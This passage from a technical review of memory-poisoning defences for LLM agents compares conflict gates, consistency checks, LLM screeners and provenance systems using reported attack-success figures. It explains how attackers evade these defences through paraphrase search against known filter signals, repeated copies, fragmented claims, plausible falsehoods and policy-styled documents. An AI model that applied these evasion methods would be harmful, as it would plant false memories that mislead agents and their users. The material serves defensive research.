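| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 49.8% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no defence | 10.9% | 9.0% | 30.9% | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, SAFE-Mem | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
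| Qwen3.8-Flash, no defence | 41.1% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 42.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, SAFE-Mem | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

A rewrite that declared the claim consistent with policy made the attack more effective on two undefended models and slightly less effective on Haiku. No rewrite changed SAFE-Mem's results by more than 1.4 percentage points, because SAFE-Mem limits a memory's use according to the channel it came through, regardless of its wording.

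Li and colleagues didn't test these rewrites against a contradiction check. The effect of declaring consistency with the policy probably depends on how the conflict gate is designed. If the gate splits text into claims, the declaration becomes a separate claim, and the gate still compares the planted claim with the policy separately. If the gate scores the whole text, the declaration could lower the contradiction score. A prompted model might also accept the declaration as true.

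The rewrites used fixed templates, so they are weaker than those of an attacker who tries a wording, learns whether it worked and tries again. A test of the filter SENTINEL included such an attacker. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, designed SENTINEL to stop forged records of an agent's own reasoning, which claim that a required safety check has already taken place so that the agent skips it. The filter scores each entry on five signals in its wording and structure, and doesn't use NLI. In their tests, SENTINEL cut attack success from as much as 100% to as little as 0%, with no false alarms on 326 benign records. They acknowledged that it would offer little protection against someone who knew the signals and paraphrased around them.

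In August, Rahman and Kim (2026) automated that attacker in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. They gave a language model the list of signals and asked for notes that would convince the agent without triggering their reproduction of the filter. After each attempt, they told the model whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had ignored it.

| Agent's model | Notes that worked with no defence | Notes that worked against SENTINEL |
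|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 62% |

The search stopped after ten successes, which inflates the rates, but comparing the columns still shows that SENTINEL gave no benefit. The first batch of eight notes already contained one that worked on each model. SENTINEL also blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations in this study, perhaps because some genuine records were worded like forgeries.

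An NLI classifier should be harder to evade than a list of signals, because a paraphrase that keeps the conflict should still score as a contradiction. The attacker has to find wording that the classifier labels neutral but the agent still acts on. However, the widely used classifiers are public, so an attacker can download one and test drafts against a likely policy before sending anything.

A small classifier may also be worse than the agent at understanding hints. When Rahman and Kim tried reworded notes that they had written by hand, 98% of attacks succeeded on undefended GPT-4o and 44% on Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better grasp of what the notes implied. If they are right, a strong agent with a weak classifier is vulnerable because it will act on implications that the classifier doesn't detect. But more capable models aren't always easier to attack. In Li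 and colleagues' tests without a defence, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time on GPT-5.6-terra and 49.8% on the older GPT-4o-mini.

### Several copies of the same claim

An attacker can also exploit a check that looks for agreement between memories. *A-MemGuard* compares the memories retrieved for a task with one another, because poisoned entries can look harmless individually. If most of the retrieved memories are paraphrases of the same false claim, the true memory may appear to be the inconsistent one.

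Li and colleagues measured attack success on the MPBench cases that repeat their claim, grouped by the number of paraphrased copies.

| Copies | Cases | GPT-4o-mini: no defence | GPT-4o-mini: A-MemGuard | GPT-5.6-terra: no defence | GPT-5.6-terra: A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 344 | 45.1% | 36.0% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 18 | 38.9% | 16.7% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 226 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 36.7% | 14.2% |

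On GPT-4o-mini, attack success against A-MemGuard was 36.0% with three copies and 68.1% with five. Li and colleagues conclude that the copies had become the consensus. Their table supports this only weakly, because the three-copy and five-copy attacks are different, and the five-copy attacks were also much more effective without a defence. A-MemGuard lowered success by about 9 percentage points with three copies and 8 with five. On GPT-5.6-terra, it did better with five copies than with three. A fair test would use the same attack and change only the number of copies.

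A conflict gate that compares each candidate only with operator-written policies isn't open to this attack, because copies don't change the policy.

### Fragments that look harmless

Spreading a claim over several entries defeats any check that examines them one at a time. In the MemPoison benchmark, published in July, Gao and colleagues give an example with three messages. The first mentions two deployment environments, the second describes the new one as faster, and the third gives the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent that retrieves all three may send its next release there.

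They compared such fragments with single harmful entries and with dormant entries, which take effect only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker intended.

| Defence | Single entry | Fragments | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at the write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
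| Prompted Qwen3-8B judge at the write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about 89% of the single-entry attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56% of the fragment attacks. It is not an NLI classifier. For a candidate x and a trusted memory m, it computes

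risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u,

where a measures how many words they share, s is a mismatch between identifiers such as web addresses, and u marks words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the candidate if the risk exceeds 0.58 for any trusted memory. The first two messages in the example contain no address, so they can exceed that limit only if they share most of their words with a trusted memory and also contain update language.

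An NLI classifier would have the same difficulty for a different reason. It would correctly label each message neutral towards a policy that names the approved deployment address, unless the third message also included an instruction to use the new environment.

The consistency check left accuracy on clean tasks almost unchanged, at 93.7% compared with 94.4% without it. This is weak evidence about false rejections, because the system stored the clean background memories without checking them.

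A fragment attack works only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together. With write-time defences, 38.6% of fragment attacks got into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve every piece. When the agent did retrieve the pieces together, they caused the harmful response 83.6% of the time.

### Training on harder examples

One way to counter evasive wording is to train the classifier on it. *UNMASK* used a language model to look for shortcuts in the training data and then trained BERT-base to rely on them less. Accuracy on the HANS pairs with misleading overlap rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by less than a point. But guessing between HANS's two labels would give 50%, and the results varied between three training runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so an operator would have to test each trained copy instead of relying on the average.

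Training also helps mostly with wording that the developers anticipated. In *eTracer*, training on constructed contradictions made a classifier worse at detecting natural ones. In Adversarial NLI, people found new errors in every round, and attackers can do the same after each update. The training is still worthwhile if it removes the easiest evasions and the operator checks that false rejections haven't risen.

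### Rewriting claims in a standard form

A gate can instead rewrite every claim before comparing it, which works well for presuppositions. The VISTA system described earlier spells out assumptions when it splits text, so it should turn "The museum's café closes at five" into two claims, that the museum has a café and that the café closes at five. The first plainly contradicts "The museum has no café".

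Shil and Samui go further with a system that finds inconsistencies in chatbot conversations. A language model turns each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, with labels for details such as whether it states a fact, gives advice or describes a hypothetical case. Rules then compare the parts. One flags opposite relations, such as "increases" and "decreases", and another flags different numbers attached to similar relations. The system doesn't use an NLI classifier and wasn't built to resist attackers.

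The number rule would catch a changed boiling point, but it doesn't distinguish a limit from an exact value. "Members may borrow up to five books" and "Members may borrow three books" are compatible even though their numbers differ. The rule also compares numbers only between statements of the same type, so an attacker could avoid it by presenting a new limit as advice.

When a user asks for a change, the system also leaves the old statement out of the comparison, so that it doesn't penalise a chatbot for following the request. If a memory gate accepted change requests from any text, an attacker could exempt a false claim from the check by calling it an update.

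Rewriting sentences into a standard form doesn't help much if the classifier still counts shared words. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* replaced sentences with graphs of their meaning, which record who did what to whom. Models trained on the graphs alone labelled 98.3% of HANS pairs as entailment, compared with 94.7% for models trained on text. Models that received both text and graphs predicted non-entailment more often, but their overall performance on HANS didn't improve.

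### Using several checkers

Two checkers help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of evasive candidates. If their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they fail on the same candidates, 20% still do. Two classifiers trained on MultiNLI have probably learned many of the same shortcuts from it. False rejections also add up when either checker can block a candidate.

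*TRIS* (2026) tests a filter for retrieved documents whose layers use different evidence. The filter held attack success to 3% on the question-answering dataset Natural Questions when the poison kept the attacker's original wording. Paraphrasing got the poison past the layer that checks wording, and nearly all of it still ranked high enough to be retrieved. Paraphrasing had little effect on another layer, which checks the geometry of embeddings. That layer alone lowered the paraphrased attack's success from 45% to 32% on Natural Questions and from 77% to 44% on HotpotQA, which helps but is still far from the original 3%. The attacker knew how the filter was built but didn't optimise against the language-model judge in its remaining layer.

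Gao and colleagues' combined defence also used different evidence, and it roughly halved the success of fragments and dormant entries compared with the consistency check alone. A prompted model or a check on sources is therefore likely to improve a conflict gate more than a second NLI classifier would.

### Checking memories together

The most direct defence against a contradiction split into fragments is to check the fragments together. When "Dana may use the pool" arrives, the gate can retrieve the earlier entry about Dana's membership, join the two and compare the combined text with the rule. This check can catch the conflict at the last write, provided the search finds the earlier fragments.

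Checking every group of memories is impractical because a store of 500 contains about 20.7 million groups of three. The gate can therefore only check entries about the same person or thing, and an attacker can make these harder to match by using different names for that person or thing. Combining entries into longer texts may also cause more false alarms.

A system can postpone the group check until retrieval, when it knows which memories the agent is about to use. In the shared-memory experiment described earlier, Khan and colleagues found that showing debating agents both sides of a conflict raised their answer F1 on attacked questions from 0.116 to 0.456 and reduced successful attacks. On a second dataset, successful attacks fell only from 3 to 2 of 67, too small a change to confirm the security benefit. The method also relies on grouping statements that give different answers about the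 same subject and relation, so it wouldn't group fragments, which don't give such answers.

Paraphrasing doesn't affect the metadata check in *MemShield*, which looks for shared writers, times and contexts instead of conflicts between memories. An attacker could still spread the fragments over several accounts and weeks, but that takes more work than rewording a sentence and increases the chance that the agent never retrieves them all together.

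## False statements that contradict nothing, and records of source

An attacker doesn't need evasive wording if nothing on file conflicts with the lie. Suppose a company is about to pay a new caterer, Dunmore, and an email to the company's agent says Dunmore's bank account ends in 5518. The real account ends in 7702, but the company has no record of either number. An NLI classifier should label both numbers neutral towards every reference statement.

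### Why a text-only check can't tell them apart

A text-only check cannot distinguish a false statement from the corresponding true one if it uses only the candidate and the reference statements, if no reference statement, alone or combined with others, bears on the matter, and if the attacker words the false statement as an honest person would word the true one. The check then has the same evidence in both cases, so it admits such falsehoods as often as the corresponding truths. For example, a gate that stores 95% of true statements about unfamiliar matters also stores 95% of such false ones, and changing its threshold changes both rates equally.

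Each premise can be false. A prompted language model can use general knowledge as well as the texts it is given, so it might reject a false claim about a famous company. But general knowledge doesn't cover Dunmore's account number, or most things that people tell their assistants.

An operator can also make more falsehoods contradict a reference statement by keeping closed lists. If the reference statement is "Our only suppliers are Ames, Boyd and Cole", any memory that names Dunmore as a supplier contradicts it. However, the gate also blocks memories that name a genuine new supplier until somebody updates the list.

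The wording of an attack often reveals it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) planted false items in documents that six language models read as office assistants, with no NLI check. About half the items were blunt commands to ignore an earlier setting, and the others stated a new detail. Five of the models saved something from 12% of the blunt documents and 53% of the plain ones, while the sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, did so for all of them. Some of this caution had little to do with whether the items were true. GPT-6 Luna saved none of eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, apparently because it was wary of bank details in general.

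*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports a test with attacks disguised as ordinary memories. A prompted language model scored each memory for maliciousness from 0 to 100. At the most permissive threshold, 55.6% of attacks succeeded. A stricter threshold cut this to 25.9% while still allowing every legitimate action, so the wording revealed some attacks. An even stricter one cut attack success to 3.7% but allowed only a third of legitimate actions.

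Some of the falsehoods planted in Motwani's tests contradicted a detail the user had given, while others supplied a detail the user had never mentioned and so contradicted nothing. The table shows how often each kind later caused a wrong action when the agent had no defence. Each figure is based on 50 planted items.

| Model | Contradicted the user's detail | Filled a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 100% |
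| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 22% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 0% |

On five of the six models, the poison that a conflict gate can't catch was also the more effective kind, probably because no true entry competed with it.

### 360 plain falsehoods

*Utility Under Attack*, from August 2026, measures how much damage such statements can do when a write screen is running. It uses LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it in the question's terms. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchanges gave the number as 15.

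The 360 planted memories made up only about 1.2% of the total, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. For every question, a planted memory ranked first in the search, and planted memories filled a fifth of the retrieved text. The attacker made only one attempt and didn't tune the wording to the search or the screen.

The screen had four stages. It checked the size and format of each entry, looked for passwords and personal data, applied rules for typical injection phrases, and passed doubtful or untrusted entries to a language-model classifier. The planted memories all carried an untrusted label, so they qualified for the classifier too, but the screen rejected none of them.

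None of the four stages compared an entry with anything already in memory, although the user's original exchanges were still there and contained the answer. The paper argues that a screen would have to know the answer to recognise the poison, which would make the memory unnecessary, but a screen could have looked for the answer in those exchanges. The result is therefore strong evidence against screens that examine an entry by itself, and weaker evidence against gates that compare it with stored facts.

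Whether an NLI gate would have done better depends on its reference set. It would almost certainly have admitted all 360 memories if it had compared them with company policies, since no policy concerns anyone's playlists. Comparing them with the user's earlier exchanges would have given it a fair chance, because the playlist numbers conflict and the search would probably have found the true one. In a related run on the same questions, the search returned the true evidence about 99% of the time despite the poison.

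Other cases would have been harder for the gate. Of the 500 questions in the full benchmark, 133 need facts from several sessions. If a user mentions museum visits in four conversations, a false total of six doesn't contradict any single conversation. Another 78 questions concern facts that changed, and there the gate would also block true updates. The order of arrival also helped the gate, because the poison came after the true history.

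### Documents that look like company policy

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (May 2026) tested a poisoned document that imitates the operator's own compliance policy. An attacker uploads this one document to a memory shared by three agents that write financial or medical reports. It leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that data-protection rules prohibit in such reports.

Four safety classifiers checked 70 of these documents at upload and at retrieval, and also checked the finished reports. Two flagged nothing at any stage, including AprielGuard, which its developers trained on memory poisoning. The paper's abstract reports that none of the four flagged anything, but its detailed results show that the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the uploads. Sixty-five documents met the main criterion of passing the first two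 classifiers and changing the agents' reports. The other five failed only because the agents included the identifiers even without the document.

The official style helped the documents avoid detection. When Ahad and colleagues reduced five of them to bare commands, one classifier caught four, and AprielGuard caught one.

These classifiers screen for harmful or manipulative text, not contradictions. A conflict gate that held the real data-protection rule should do better here than with Dunmore's account number, because most of the documents call for something the rule forbids. It would have more trouble with the ten documents that never name the identifier and only describe a procedure that leads to including it. The operator would also have to keep the reference statements out of the shared memory, because the attacker could add rules there.

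Ahad and colleagues also tested A-MemGuard's consistency check. It caught 7 of 14 poisoned documents and blocked 8 of 10 legitimate compliance documents, a false-positive rate of 80%. With only ten legitimate documents, the true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%, but even 49% would make the tool unusable for a compliance department.

### Screening at write and at recall

Prompted language models can do much better when the poison looks suspicious. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested them in November on 360 attacks from MPBench, 60 from each class. A language model followed a written policy to block suspected poison before storage, at recall, or at both points. The researchers submitted the poisoned memories directly instead of testing whether an agent would choose to save them. The table shows how often the agent's answer was free of the poison's influence.

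| Screening | All attacks | Worst attack class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 25.00% |
| At write | 85.00% | 68.33% |
| At recall | 82.22% | 65.00% |
| At both | 88.61% | 68.33% |

The second check added little because the two checks tended to miss the same attacks. Without screening, 216 attacks influenced the answer. Of these, 54 got past screening at write and 64 got past screening at recall. If the checks had failed independently, about 16 would have got past both, but 41 did.

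The difference from the 360 plain falsehoods is probably due to what the attackers planted. MPBench's poison includes permission to skip a check or to trust an outside party, which a language model can recognise as risky without evidence of whether it is true. A wrong number of playlists shows no such sign of risk.

Goel and colleagues do not report a false-rejection rate for these security policies. In a separate test, the same screening layer enforced users' own rules about what to store, such as a ban on health information, and 15.5% of the facts those rules allowed were missing afterwards. The share lost when screening for poison could be higher or lower.

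### Limiting what a statement may do

The text of the email doesn't show whether Dunmore's account number is real, but the system that runs the agent can record that the number came from an outsider. With this provenance recorded, the agent can store the number and still refuse to send money to it. The restriction depends on the channel the email arrived through, so the email's wording makes no difference. A gate also no longer has to check whether the statement is true before it is written to memory.

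*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes a strict version of this idea, called TMA-NM. When the system stores an entry, it records the entry's origin and sets how the agent may use it. Statements from the user or a trusted tool may drive an action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes may inform its answers. Outside content may appear in answers with its source, but it may not drive any action.

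These limits also apply to anything the agent makes from the entry. If it summarises the caterer's email, the summary is as untrusted as the email, however official it sounds. Text from an untrusted source also stays untrusted when a trusted tool repeats it. To act on the account number, the agent needs either confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, or the user's approval of that exact payment.

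The paper tested this on its own benchmark with eight language models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 84% of the time when the agent read the poison directly and 68% when a summary, a tool or repetition had disguised its origin. With TMA-NM, no attacks succeeded. Every legitimate action with two trusted confirmations went through, and the rest needed the user's approval.

SAFE-Mem, by Li and colleagues, allows outside content more uses. It sorts claims into five kinds, from weakest to strongest: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A description only reports what a source asserted, while a permission changes what the agent may do. Each claim c also has an authority, the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish. The user's own words have the authority to grant a permission, but a web page has only the authority to supply a description. With κ for the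 kind and α for the authority, the claim's effective level is the lower of the two:

λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)).

Suppose a web page claims that Alice's team has approved a certain password manager. The claim is a permission, but the page only has authority to provide descriptions, so SAFE-Mem treats the claim as a description. If Alice later asks what the page said, the agent can use the claim. If she asks which password manager her team should adopt, SAFE-Mem leaves the claim out of the context because the answer requires a preference.

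Each claim also has a scope, which is the set of people its authority covers. Li and colleagues tested this with the MINJA attack on a medical agent whose users share one memory. The agent drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the targeted questions, but SAFE-Mem stopped all of that code from running because that patient's number appeared only in another user's entries. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

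### Security and retained memory on MPBench

Li and colleagues compared both systems on MPBench. These are the results with GPT-5.6-terra:

| Defence | Attack success | Requests to remember that worked | Unrequested claims not asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The third column covers 249 cases in which the user explicitly asked the agent to remember something. TMA-NM and SAFE-Mem stopped almost the same share of attacks, but TMA-NM lost nine in ten of these requests. Most of them came with outside content, and TMA-NM's test withheld everything derived from such content. SAFE-Mem checks each sentence separately, so the user's request keeps the user's authority even when a web page is pasted below it.

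TMA-NM's poor result here is consistent with the perfect one in its own paper, which counted actions with two trusted confirmations. TMA-NM's designer meant it to control actions, while MPBench mostly measures answers. A looser version that restricted only security-relevant values let 39.4% of attacks through on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 49.8% without a defence. On the three other models Li and colleagues tested, the strict version stopped slightly more attacks than SAFE-Mem but preserved at most 9.6% of the requests.

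SAFE-Mem is weakest against documents that only suggest something about the user (last column). The agent later stated the suggestion as fact in about half of these cases.

SAFE-Mem allows poison into memory by design. On GPT-5.6-terra, it stored the planted memory in 38.0% of attacks, more than the 21.9% in the undefended system. But the poison entered the context for the later request in only 1.1% of cases, compared with 30.2% without a defence.

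### Checking contradictions after settling authority

SAFE-Mem includes a contradiction check, but it runs after retrieval and never blocks a write. When a request arrives, the system first discards claims whose level or scope doesn't fit. It then retrieves the four most relevant of the rest and groups any that concern the same subject and relation. A prompted language model judges whether two claims in a group can both be true. If they can't, the claim with the higher authority stands, and the system marks the other as contested. If the two have equal authority, the system marks both, and the agent reports the disagreement.

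This order gives a reason to prefer one of two conflicting claims, which a contradiction label does not. In the earlier example of Maya's address, a web page saying she moved to Bristol can't displace her own statement that she lives in Leeds. A false alarm also does less harm than it would in a conflict gate, because the contested claim stays in memory.

The rule is less helpful when Maya really moves. Her old and new statements both have her authority, so the rule would mark both as contested unless their dates show that each was true at a different time. SAFE-Mem handled honest updates better overall in the one test that measured them, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LongMemEval questions about changed facts from 64.1% to 78.2%.

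Some false statements still get through because they involve no claim to authority. If a competitor publishes a false report that Dunmore failed a hygiene inspection, and the user asks whether the caterer has had any problems, the agent needs only a description to answer. No other claim contradicts the report, so the agent may repeat it. Li and colleagues place such false facts outside SAFE-Mem's scope and suggest adding a defence that examines content.

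SAFE-Mem also relies on a language model to decide what kind of claim a question needs. When judging whether a description was enough, GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels on 94.0% of requests and GPT-4o-mini on 85.3%. One kind of mistake lets outside claims into an answer that should exclude them.

### Lost and inherited labels

A source label protects an agent only while it stays with the statement. FIDES, an earlier defence, keeps its labels in the running session. Ahad and colleagues found that FIDES had lost the label by the next session in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101. They then stored the label in the database beside each document and removed instructions from outside documents at retrieval, which blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. Their version can still fail when an agent summarises an outside document, because the summary can enter memory labelled as internal.

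Making summaries inherit the lowest trust among their sources closes that gap but can damage memories that came from the user. In Motwani's experiment, one setting merged entries about the same topic and gave the merged entry the lowest trust among its sources. When this combined a user's statement with an outside document, the agent began to distrust the statement, and the merged entry later expired. With no attacker present, the share of requests that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed correctly without asking the user fell from 100% to 70%.

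That setting showed the labels to the model but left it to decide what to do with them. Attack success fell to 0–1% on four of the six models, but was still 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama 4 Maverick. When the system enforced the labels and stopped merging trusted entries with untrusted ones, attacks succeeded only if the user approved them. Every model then completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, a moderate drop from 89–100% with no defence. Some of the drop came from genuine outside facts that expired because nobody had confirmed them.

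### Mistaken approvals and compromised sources

Enforcement often leaves the final decision to the user, who may get it wrong. Motwani tested only simulated users. On Llama, 4.7% of attacks succeeded when the user approved one in ten harmful requests, and 15.3% succeeded when the user approved half. In the caterer example, the user might not know the right account number either, and would have to phone Dunmore to check it before approving.

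SAFE-Mem has a similar weakness. When a user asks the agent to remember a web page's recommendation, the recommendation gains the user's authority, even if text on the page persuaded the user to ask.

A trusted source can also be compromised. In tests of TMA-NM with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, because the system required confirmation from two. An attacker who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Two sources that shared a provider were just as dangerous until the system counted them as one. Requiring three confirmations stopped the attacks, but the system then has to ask the user more often when fewer than three sources are available.

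### When a low ranking makes the truth disappear

Some systems use provenance only to rank memories at retrieval. The one in *Utility Under Attack* adds a similarity score and a trust score, each multiplied by a weight, along with some smaller terms. Internal memories have a trust score of 0.7 and outside ones a score of 0. If the other terms are equal, an internal memory outranks an outside one only when the outside memory's advantage in similarity is less than

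0.7 × (trust weight) / (similarity weight).

With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the ranking could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The planted memories reused the question's wording, which made them 0.32 more similar to it than the true ones, so the ranking barely helped. Accuracy was 31.7% with the ranking and 30.0% without it.

Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%, but the resulting penalty was so large that it effectively excluded all outside content. In another test with no poison, the evidence needed to answer each question carried the untrusted label. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and none of the evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. An attacker could exploit this by getting true information into memory through an untrusted channel, so that the agent would never retrieve it. An overcautious developer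 who labelled a reliable source as untrusted would cause the same loss.

The paper proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from outside sources, while reserving some space for them. The limit would keep outside content from crowding out trusted memories, and the reserved space would keep it from being excluded, but the paper doesn't test this design.
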